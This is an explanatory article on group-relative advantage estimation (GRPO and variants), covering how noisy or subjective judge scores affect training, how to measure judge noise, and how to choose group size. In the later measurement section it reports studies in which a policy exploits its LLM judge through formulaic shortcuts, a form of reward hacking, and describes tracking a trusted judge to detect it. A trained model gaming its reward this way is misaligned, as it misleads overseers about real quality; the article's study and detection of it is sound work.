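# Group-relative advantage estimation with noisy and subjective rewards

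## How a group of scores becomes a training update

Group-relative advantage estimation is a reinforcement learning technique for training language models. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to improve a model's mathematics, then used it for its reasoning model R1. Other developers have since applied it to tool use and to general conversation, where no answer key exists.

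The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a numerical reward rᵢ. A person sometimes supplies the reward, but more often a program does. A verifier marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by comparing a final answer with a key or by running tests on code. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score answers. A judge is a language model instructed to score or compare answers. The algorithm uses the rewards to compute an advantage Aᵢ for each answer, which sets how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely. Errors in the rewards affect the policy only through the advantages, so the advantage formula determines how much harm they do.

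### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training aims to raise J, the average reward of the answers that the policy gives. The gradient of J is the direction in which to change the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, so that J rises fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly, since that would mean scoring every possible answer. The policy gradient theorem makes it possible to estimate the gradient from samples:

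∇J = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and E is an average over answers sampled from the policy. The term ∇ log π(y | x), called the push towards y here, is the change in parameters that most quickly makes y more likely. The update moves the parameters along the push towards each sampled answer, in proportion to that answer's reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula step by step and traces the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams.

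The gradient estimate is right on average, but an estimate from a single sample can be far off. For example, a toy policy might have one parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly, and answer correctly a quarter of the time. Each sample's estimate is the reward multiplied by the derivative of the answer's log-probability, which is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the true gradient is 0.1875. Raising the rewards to 11 and 10 leaves the true gradient unchanged, because right answers still score one point more, but a single sample now gives an estimate of either 8.25 or −2.5, and the variance is about 21.7. Subtracting the average reward, 10.25, before multiplying changes the two possible estimates to 0.5625 and 0.0625. The expected value is still 0.1875, and the variance falls to about 0.047.

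The number subtracted from each reward is called a baseline. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, because probabilities must sum to one. Making some answers more likely makes others less likely, so the pushes average to zero over the policy's own answers (0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0), and multiplying them by a constant still gives zero. This argument requires that the baseline not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from, though it may depend on the prompt. A natural choice is the policy's expected reward on that prompt, called the value. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the value gives the smallest error of any baseline that depends only on the prompt, provided the squared size of the pushes is uncorrelated with the rewards.

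### From a value model to a group mean

The value is unknown, and the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it. This takes a lot of memory. According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), PPO must hold up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the value model and the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* describes another difficulty, which is specific to language. The value model must make a prediction at every token (a word or word fragment), but the reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so there is little to train the intermediate predictions on.

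GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, which removes the need for a value model. The DeepSeek researchers drew mathematics questions from a pool of about 144,000, sampled 64 answers to each, and scored the answers with a learned reward model, so the method worked with imperfect rewards from the start. Their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

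A group mean is a rough guess at the value when G is small, but it improves quickly. Zhou and colleagues proved that, without the division introduced below, the squared error of the group-based gradient equals that of an ideal algorithm with access to the true value, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of G. At 64 answers they consider the remainder negligible. Their proof also recasts the update as an average over all pairs of answers in the group, in which each pair contributes

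½ · (rᵢ − rⱼ) · (push towards i − push towards j)

Written this way, the method compares answers in pairs. Each pair moves probability from the worse-scored answer to the better-scored one, unless their rewards are equal, in which case it has no effect.

### The GRPO formula

Subtracting the group's mean from each reward is centring. GRPO goes one step further and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the two steps together are standardization:

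Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

The small constant ε keeps the denominator above zero when all the rewards are equal.

Suppose a verifier marks eight answers to a mathematics problem and accepts two of them. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With other numbers of right answers, the same group of eight gives:

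| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Centred reward (right / wrong) | Standardized advantage (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. The last row shows a tied group, in which all answers receive the same reward. Tied groups are also called "degenerate" or "zero-variance" in the literature.

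The advantages in a group always sum to zero. In the example, the two right answers contribute a total of +3.46 and the six wrong ones −3.46. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages, because the mean shifts by the same constant. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change them either, apart from the tiny effect of ε, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. A verifier that gives rewards of 1 and −1 therefore produces the same advantages as one that gives 1 and 0.

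Centring the scores suits reward models because it removes the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which training leaves arbitrary. The usual training loss for a reward model, as given by Ahmadian and colleagues, depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A score of 3.1 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as a 3.1 on another. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar point in favour of GRPO: reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and GRPO uses their scores to make the same kind of comparison.

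The squared advantages sum to G in every group that is not tied. For the example, 2 × 3 + 6 × ⅓ = 8. In practice the sum is only about G, because ε lowers it slightly and software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G gets a total of G − 1. Every untied group therefore carries the same total weight, whether its scores run from 0 to 10 or from 7.0 to 7.1. No standardized advantage can exceed √(G − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight, so Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) overstate the danger in *REINFORCE++* when they warn that the advantage explodes if a group's rewards nearly coincide. The problem is that nearly equal rewards produce advantages of ordinary size, so a trivial difference or scoring noise counts as much as a real difference in quality.

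The advantage then enters a loss function that GRPO takes from PPO. Every token of answer i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. The algorithm multiplies it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and clips that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy. A further term penalizes drift from the reference copy. The DeepSeek researchers took a single step per batch, so the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. The update is then the policy gradient with Aᵢ in place of the reward, along with the drift penalty and a division by the answer's length.

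### Centring and the leave-one-out baseline

The group mean includes rᵢ, so it violates the condition that a baseline must not depend on the answer being scored. The leave-one-out baseline bᵢ, the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers, meets this condition because the policy samples those answers independently of answer i, given the prompt. Subtracting bᵢ therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

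For centring the breach turns out not to matter. The group's total reward is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so its mean is that sum divided by G, and subtracting the mean from rᵢ gives

rᵢ − mean(r) = ((G − 1) / G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

In the example, a right answer has a leave-one-out baseline of 1/7, since one of the other seven answers is right. Its leave-one-out advantage is 0.857, and seven-eighths of that is 0.75, the centred reward in the table. Bay and Yearick (2026) state this identity for any set of rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show that, on average, the centred advantage is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage. Because this factor is the same for every answer and every prompt, centring alone keeps the direction of the true gradient, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the smaller size.

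That result requires that the answers come from the policy being updated and that each reward depend only on its own answer. A judge who ranks all eight answers together violates the second condition. A very good answer i pushes the other seven down the ranking, so their rewards, and the baseline computed from them, depend on answer i. Randomness in the scoring does not cause this problem. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves that, for agents whose rewards depend partly on luck in their environment, the leave-one-out estimate stays unbiased even when all the attempts in a group share the same luck.

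Standardization has no comparable guarantee, because its divisor depends on every reward in the group, including rᵢ. The division changes the length of each group's update but not its direction. This changes how much each group counts, so an average over many groups can point in a different direction from the true gradient. Leave-one-out advantages don't avoid this problem if the algorithm standardizes them too. As *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) points out, the factor (G − 1)/G cancels and the result is GRPO again.

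Several well-known methods differ from GRPO mainly in how they treat the mean and the standard deviation:

- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training from earlier work by Kool and co-authors, subtracts the mean reward of the other answers and does not divide.
- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), centres the rewards and removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by answer length.
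- DAPO, from *DAPO* (2025) by ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers, keeps GRPO's formula but discards tied groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, alongside changes to clipping, to the weighting of tokens and to the treatment of overlong answers.
- REINFORCE++, from Hu and colleagues, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch in place of the group's; its "with baseline" version subtracts the group mean first.

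### Four defects of a reward

This arithmetic takes the rewards as given. Suppose for now that each answer has a true quality, which the reward is meant to measure. The measurement can fail in four ways, which need different remedies.

Random error changes from one scoring to the next. A judge might give an essay 7 out of 10, then give the same text 8 on a second reading. If the errors average to zero for every answer, a centred update is still correct on average but varies more. Averaging several scores for each answer reduces the added variation.

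Scoring an answer repeatedly and averaging the results does not remove systematic error. In the DAPO team's runs, any answer that hit the length limit was penalised, however sound its reasoning. The team calls this reward noise, but scoring the same answer again would have produced the same penalty. When they left the cut-off answers out of the update, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36. A systematic error does harm only where it treats answers to the same prompt differently. For example, a judge that favours long answers teaches the policy to write long answers, whereas a judge that takes two points off every answer has no effect, because centring removes the two points.

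When every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. The tie may be accurate if a verifier has accepted all eight solutions to an easy problem. But if a judge gives eight essays a 4 on a five-point scale, the scores probably leave out differences that a careful reader would see, and the policy cannot learn from them.

The remaining problem is that a judge may rank every answer correctly but score them on a scale with uneven steps. Moving from 6 to 7 might require fixing a serious factual mistake, while moving from 7 to 8 might require only a smoother opening sentence. Standardization corrects for a scale that is shifted or stretched evenly, but not for uneven steps. Suppose three answers deserve 1, 2 and 3, which gives standardized advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If a judge scores them 1, 2 and 9 instead, the advantages become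 −0.84, −0.56 and +1.40. Although the judge ranked the answers correctly, the update now makes the middle answer less likely when it should have left it alone.

### Rewards that are opinions

A score can be in error only if there is a correct score. There is one for a sum or a unit test, but there may be none for a condolence letter, a joke or a reply to a moral dilemma, and competent raters can disagree about these without anyone making a mistake. One reader wants the letter short and plain, another wants it warm and full of memories, and each would give the same score again next week.

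Suppose that 60% of a pool of readers approve of the short letter. If the training run asks one reader at random and gives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, the reward varies with the reader chosen. The GRPO formula treats this variation exactly like random error, and averaging over many readers reduces it in the same way. But the resulting average, 0.6, depends on the pool as much as on the letter. A pool from another country or generation could average 0.3, even if every reader were just as careful. Asking one reader twice would not reveal this dependence, because that reader would give the same answer both times.

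Bereket and Leskovec treat both human preferences and the results of biological experiments as outcomes that can vary even when the prompt and the answer stay fixed. The same arithmetic applies to both, but the target is less clear for preferences. An experiment has a long-run frequency that its designers want the model to predict. Someone who trains on opinions must first decide whose opinions count and whether their average is the right target. A low score for the short letter might come from a careless judge, a judge with a settled bias against short letters, or a thoughtful reader with different taste. The formula receives the same number in each case, so it makes the letter less likely by the same amount.

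## Measuring how noisy the scores are

A reward can be written as the sum of two parts:

rᵢ = fᵢ + eᵢ

Here fᵢ is the true quality of answer i and eᵢ is the error in its score. For a matter of opinion, fᵢ could be the average approval of a chosen pool of readers. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the errors do more or less harm depending on how much the answers to one prompt really differ. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two:

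SNR = (variance of f within the group) / (variance of e)

If the true qualities in a group and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of one point, the SNR is 1. With the same judge, the SNR is 4 on a prompt whose answers differ twice as much in quality, and 0.25 on one whose answers differ half as much.

### The chance of pushing an answer the wrong way

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive how often noise leaves the sign of an advantage correct. Let Δᵢ = fᵢ − mean(f) be the answer's true distance from the group's average. Centring the noisy reward gives

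rᵢ − mean(r) = Δᵢ + (eᵢ − mean(e))

Suppose the errors are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The mean error includes 1/G of eᵢ itself, so the centred error consists of (1 − 1/G) of eᵢ minus 1/G of each of the other G − 1 errors. Its variance is

(1 − 1/G)²σ² + (G − 1)σ²/G² = (1 − 1/G)σ²

An answer that is better than average gets a positive advantage unless the centred error is negative and larger than Δᵢ. The probability of a correct sign is therefore Φ(Δᵢ / (σ√(1 − 1/G))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For an answer one standard deviation above the mean, Δᵢ/σ equals √SNR, so

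P(right sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

By symmetry, the formula also holds for an answer one standard deviation below the mean. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes no difference, because a positive divisor never changes a sign. In a group of eight, √(1 − 1/8) is 0.935, and an SNR of 1 gives Φ(1.07), or 0.86. The formula gives these values at other noise levels, with a second column for answers only half a standard deviation from the mean:

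| SNR (G = 8) | Right sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Right sign, half a standard deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Tossing a coin would give 0.50. Larger groups do not make the individual signs more reliable. At an SNR of 1, the first figure is 0.84 even in an infinitely large group.

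Real errors are rarely independent and Gaussian. A verifier's error on a right-or-wrong question can only be 0, +1 or −1, and its direction depends on whether the answer was right. Zheng and colleagues therefore call their figures a best case. One reason they give is that errors on answers to the same prompt are correlated. In this model, though, correlation can also help, because centring removes any error that all the answers share. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the centred error shrinks to (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/G)σ². Correlation does harm when the errors depend on a feature that only some of the answers share. Suppose four of the eight answers use a table and the judge overrates all four by the same amount. All four errors then make tables more likely, whereas independent errors would partly cancel in the update.

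### Repeating a judgment and rewording the answer

The formula needs a value for σ², and the obvious way to estimate it is to score the same answer several times. With a language-model judge, much of the variation between repeats comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats to the chosen temperature of 0.7. Setting the temperature to zero hardly changed how severe each judge was. Repeats can therefore make a judge look reliable or unreliable without revealing much about whether its scores are right.

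Zheng and colleagues tested a second source of variation, the way an answer presents its content. They took five real travel queries and expanded each to groups of 2, 3, 5 and 8 travellers with differing needs. For each group they wrote a good, a middling and a poor plan, making 60 plans in all. They then made 55 variants of each plan, five in each of 11 families of changes. In some families, fixed rules shuffled the order in which the plan discusses the travellers, or changed its headings and bullet points. In others, a language model paraphrased the text or moved the passage about a traveller whose needs the plan neglects. The model worked from a structured record of the plan's facts, so that it would not add or drop any.

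Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored every version from 1 to 10 at temperature zero. As a control, each judge also scored the unchanged plan five times. For the good and middling plans, the variances of the scores were:

| Number of travellers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats, all three judges | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Rewordings, all three judges | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
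| Exact repeats, Gemini only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewordings, Gemini only | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |

A variance of 1.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about one point on the ten-point scale. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that rewording produced about 2.6 times as much variance as exact repetition in plans for eight people. The ratio was much the same for two people, because both variances roughly doubled from two people to eight. For poor plans, the rewording variance instead fell from 0.86 to 0.25, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. The 60 plans came from only five queries, so small differences between the columns mean little. Zheng and colleagues assume, without testing this on human graders, that a person would give all 55 versions the same score.

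The Gemini rows show why exact repeats are not enough to measure a judge's error. Gemini gave identical inputs identical scores every time, so a test that used only repeats would have put its error at zero. But in one plan for three travellers, discussing the same people in a different order raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek gave five orderings of the same plan scores ranging from 3.5 to 8.3. In training, the policy's answers differ in order and emphasis as well as in substance, and even at temperature zero a judge's response to order and emphasis produces score differences that look like differences in quality. This effect is close to random error as long as presentation is unrelated to quality. But the policy can also learn which presentation scores higher, and then the error is systematic.

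Some kinds of rewording changed the scores more than others. Across all three judges and all plans for eight people, reversing the direction of causal explanations gave a variance of 0.93, moving the evidence about a neglected traveller gave 0.90, and changing the order of travellers gave 0.85. Changing only white space, bullet style and emphasis gave 0.52, and exact repeats gave 0.34.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict on the pair. On ten of the tasks, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases. All the answers in a GRPO group normally share one instruction, so its wording does harm only if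 it changes how their scores compare. The study was small, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so judges should be more consistent when comparing a good answer with a bad one.

### Fixing the weights before scoring

A plan for several people requires two judgments: how well it serves each person, and how much each person counts. A judge that gives one overall score makes both at once. Zheng and colleagues argue that the weights implicit in such a score shift from one reading to the next. Suppose a plan satisfies one traveller at 9 out of 10 and another at 3. With equal weights it scores 6, and with weights of 60% and 40% it scores 6.6. If both travellers were satisfied at 6, the change in weights would have no effect. The researchers derive a formula for the variance that shifting weights add to the score of a plan for n people, assuming that everyone's weight varies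 by the same amount:

n²/(n − 1) × (variance of each weight) × (variance of satisfaction across the n people)

Gemini stated a weight and a satisfaction score for every traveller, and the shifts were measured by comparing the weights in each rewording with the average for that plan. The standard deviation of the weights was 5% of their mean with two travellers and 11% with eight. In one plan for five people, weight moved from three travellers with satisfaction scores of 8, 8 and 6 to two with scores of 1 and 2, which lowered the overall score by 0.69. With eight travellers, the average shift changed the overall score by 14% of the standard deviation of a plan's scores across its rewordings, and about one shift in twenty changed it by more than 38%.

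These figures do not show how often shifting weights reverse an advantage. Zheng and colleagues compare the shifts with the spread among rewordings of one plan, whereas an advantage depends on the spread among different plans for the same query. Shifting weights also explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance in these scores, and most of the variance came from the satisfaction scores.

Their remedy, DECOMPR, sets the weights before the judge receives any plan. A program reads the query and the travellers' profiles, and gives more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet. The judge then scores the plan for each traveller separately, and the program adds up the weighted scores. In the researchers' example, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, so equal weights give the plan a score of 0.72. DECOMPR gives the first traveller, who has the most constraints,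 a weight of 0.67, which lowers the plan's score to 0.55.

When the judge chose the weights, the rewording variance rose from 0.61 for two travellers to 0.96 for eight. With DECOMPR's weights it rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and with equal weights from 0.60 to 0.72, so most of the gain in stability comes from fixing the weights rather than from which weights are used. Averaging many calls to the judge would also steady the score, but the result would still depend on the weights the judge applies on average. Fixing the weights requires someone to decide openly whose needs count for more, so others can dispute the decision.

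Zheng and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 6,000 travel queries, once with each of four reward designs. On 650 held-out tasks, the model trained with DECOMPR scored 7.07 for group satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for the model trained on a single overall score and 6.17 for the starting model. Fairness between travellers rose from 48.1 to 49.8 with DECOMPR and fell to 46.4 with the overall score. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of fixed weights, because DECOMPR also replaced part of the judge's opinion with tool checks of facts and code checks of constraints.

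A third design, a rubric with fixed weights for five aspects of quality, shows that a stable score is not necessarily useful. Its rewording variance for eight travellers was 0.82, about half that of the overall score, but the model trained on it reached only 6.31.

### Errors that the answers in a group share

Answers to the same prompt are often similar, so a verifier that misgrades one may misgrade them all. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this by using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to generate eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems from three datasets. Four rule-based verifiers then compared the answers with the answer key. The strictest required an exact text match, while the most lenient accepted equivalent fractions and percentages and ignored the order of items in a list.

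Xin summarises the dependence with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in errors that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if errors fall at random across groups, and 1 if the verifier always gets either all eight answers in a group wrong or none. The estimate was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560. A standard formula from survey sampling then gives an effective sample size of 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70. For estimating the verifier's error rate, a group of eight verdicts therefore provides about as much information as 1.7 independent verdicts.

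The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was near zero for answers with units or percent signs and 0.09 for those with stray spaces, but 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a larger model gave 0.657 overall. The larger model also ran in a compressed format, so the comparison does not show that stronger policies produce more correlated errors.

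Prompt difficulty could explain much of the correlation. Suppose a verifier judges every answer correctly on half of the problems and misjudges a random half of the answers on the others. Its errors on any one problem are then independent, but the correlation across the collection is 0.33 because some groups contain many errors and others contain none. Xin acknowledges this and does not try to separate the two explanations. The correlation also comes from rule-based verdicts and the answer key, not from human labels, so it is hard to tell the verifier's mistakes from the policy's. The figure of 1.70 is therefore weak evidence against methods that assume independent errors on a given prompt.

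Xin then replayed the advantage calculation on the same answers, changing only the verifier that supplied the rewards. Switching from the strictest verifier to the most lenient changed the sign of the advantage for 0.18% of answers, and 0.83% of groups contained at least one such answer. The other pairs of verifiers disagreed less. The choice of verifier had a larger effect on which groups were tied and so gave no signal. The strictest verifier left 67.0% of groups tied and the most lenient 64.8%, so at least 2.2% of groups were tied under one but not the other.

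This fits Xin's tentative explanation that shared errors mostly make whole groups uniformly right or wrong. If a verifier rejects all eight correct fractions in a group, the group is tied, but if it rejects only two, the update makes those two correct answers less likely. Shared errors of this kind waste prompts but reverse few advantages. However, the replay cannot detect mistakes that all four verifiers make, because verifiers that make the same mistakes produce the same advantages. Two people also labelled 5,556 of the answers, chosen to cover different answer forms and patterns of agreement between verifiers. The strictest verifier was right on 75.9% of that sample.

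### A measuring routine for a training run

A team can measure the noise before training by drawing a few hundred prompts from the training set and having the policy write a full group of answers to each. The team first scores every answer several times without changing anything. It then rewords the answers without altering their content, rewords the judge's instructions, and scores the answers again. The rewards should come from the same procedure as in training, as they did when *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) compared the stability of two ways of judging. If the judge's scores vary between repeats, each rewording needs more than one score, because a single score mixes the effect of the wording with that variation.

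This test cannot detect an error that the judge makes every time, so a sample of the answers also needs trusted labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. The judge credited 10.4% of the points that the known correct verdicts marked as missing, but rejected only 0.1% of those marked as present. A team that knows its judge errs this way can rewrite the instructions or the checklist.

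The next step is to compare the error with the spread of scores inside real groups. If errors are unrelated to quality, the variance of the scores in a group is roughly the variance of true quality plus the variance of the error. Suppose the scores within groups have an average variance of 1.5, and rewording the same answer gives a variance of 1.0. The variance of true quality is then about 0.5, so the SNR is about 0.5. With groups of eight, an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the right sign about 78% of the time. The estimate of true-quality variance from a single group is very rough and can be negative, so averaging over many similar groups is better. If the judge has a lasting preference for some feature of the answers, the calculation counts part of that preference as quality, and the true SNR is lower.

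A published reliability figure cannot replace this comparison, because it depends on which answers the judge scored. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% scored between 0.01 and 0.68 on a common reliability coefficient, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Benchmarks that mix strong and weak models are therefore too easy a test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 13 judges each pair of answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of pairs when six models of very different ability had written the answers, and on 25.0% when one model had written all six, as in a GRPO group.

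The measurements go out of date as the policy changes, so they need to be repeated during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Where an answer key exists, a team can check every answer during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for all 25,600 answers in each run. The average gap between the reward's stated probabilities and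 the policy's actual accuracy was 0.074 for the proposed reward and 0.141 for a more conventional judge.

Finally, it helps to log a trusted score beside the training reward and keep it out of the update. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training answer. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%.

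A large gap between two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is harsher. But a constant difference in harshness cannot make one score fall while the other rises, so Yang and colleagues read the divergence as a sign that the policy was exploiting the training judge. They note that the trusted judge's errors might also change with the policy, so they examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the policy's answers had changed. Both suggested that the policy was using formulaic shortcuts.

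For questions of taste or value, the trusted score may have to come from people in the chosen pool, and their judgments need the same test. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders but to different students. The verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of mixed ability, and on 33.2% when they all came from one model. Because no student judged the same pair twice, these figures combine carelessness with real differences of opinion. Asking some raters to judge the same pair again, after a delay and in the same order, would help separate the two.

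## Choosing how many answers to sample and how often to judge each

A training step with B prompts, G answers per prompt and m judgments per answer requires B × G answers and B × G × m judgments. On a fixed budget, raising G means using fewer prompts, and raising m means sampling fewer answers. The best split depends on where most of the error in the update comes from.

### The best group size for a fixed budget

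Statisticians call an average over pairs of samples, such as the centred update, a U-statistic. The ordinary sample variance is another example, since it equals the average of ½(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of observations. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 how to split the error of a U-statistic into uncorrelated parts, and Zhou and colleagues applied his method to GRPO in March 2026. In November, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refined the result into an exact formula for the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient:

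error = c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

- c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt. Only more prompts reduce this part of the error.
- c₂ measures how much one answer's contribution would vary even with a perfect baseline. This part depends on the total number of answers, however they are grouped.
- c₃ measures the extra error from estimating the baseline from the other answers in the group. It grows with the variance of the rewards and the squared size of the pushes.

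If the total number of answers N = BG is fixed, the error becomes (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1)) / N. It is smallest where c₁ = c₃/(G − 1)², which gives

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

The best group size depends on the task and the current policy but not on N, so a team that can sample ten times as many answers per step should use ten times as many prompts and keep its group size. Large groups are useful when most prompts require similar changes to the model, because c₁ is then small.

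Gong and colleagues measured c₃/c₁ on five tasks after 150 training steps. It was 7 for converting numbers between bases, 291 for GSM8K and 507 for the competition problems used to train DAPO, so the best group sizes were about 4, 18 and 24. On all five tasks, c₂ and c₃ were nearly equal. Putting the measured ratios into the formula shows how much other group sizes would increase the error:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
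|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | +20% | under 1% | +20% | +74% | +188% | +420% |
| GSM8K | +73% | +19% | +4% | under 1% | +2% | +10% |

On GSM8K, any group size from 8 to 64 comes within about 10% of the smallest possible error, so training runs should show only small differences. Zhou and colleagues found small differences when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 answers per step, running each of six group sizes from 4 to 128 five times. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint from step 300 to step 800, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, once for each combination of group size and budget. The best size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest, but all 18 accuracies lay between 74.9% and 78.2%, so the shift could easily be due to chance.

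The best group size changes during training, so Gong and colleagues re-estimate it about every 50 steps from a separate pilot sample. Because c₁ is small, an unbiased estimate of it can be zero or negative, which would lead to choosing the largest group allowed. Their rule therefore adds a penalty for uncertainty, which discourages very large groups.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this adaptive rule averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5% for fixed groups of 16, 32 and 64. The error formula has a single minimum, so it cannot explain why 32 did worse than both 16 and 64. The dip suggests that chance differences between runs can reach about three points, far more than the adaptive rule's 0.6-point lead over the best fixed size. The evidence from smaller models is better because the researchers averaged five runs for each setting, and the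 adaptive rule generally scored higher in those tests. The rule added 7% to 10% to training time.

These formulas describe centred updates. With standardization and right-or-wrong rewards, small groups also weaken the average update. Bay and Yearick show that a group needs about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) answers to keep this loss below a fraction ε, where p is the probability that the policy answers correctly. For a 5% loss, that means 10 answers when p is 0.5 and 28 when p is 0.1.

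### Judging the same answer several times

Gong and colleagues assume that an answer always gets the same reward, but their formula also works when the judge makes random errors. These errors increase the variance of the rewards, which increases c₂ and c₃ but does not change c₁. Groups should therefore be larger when the judge is noisy. At an SNR of 0.25, the variance of the scores is five times the variance of true quality, so G* − 1 grows by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

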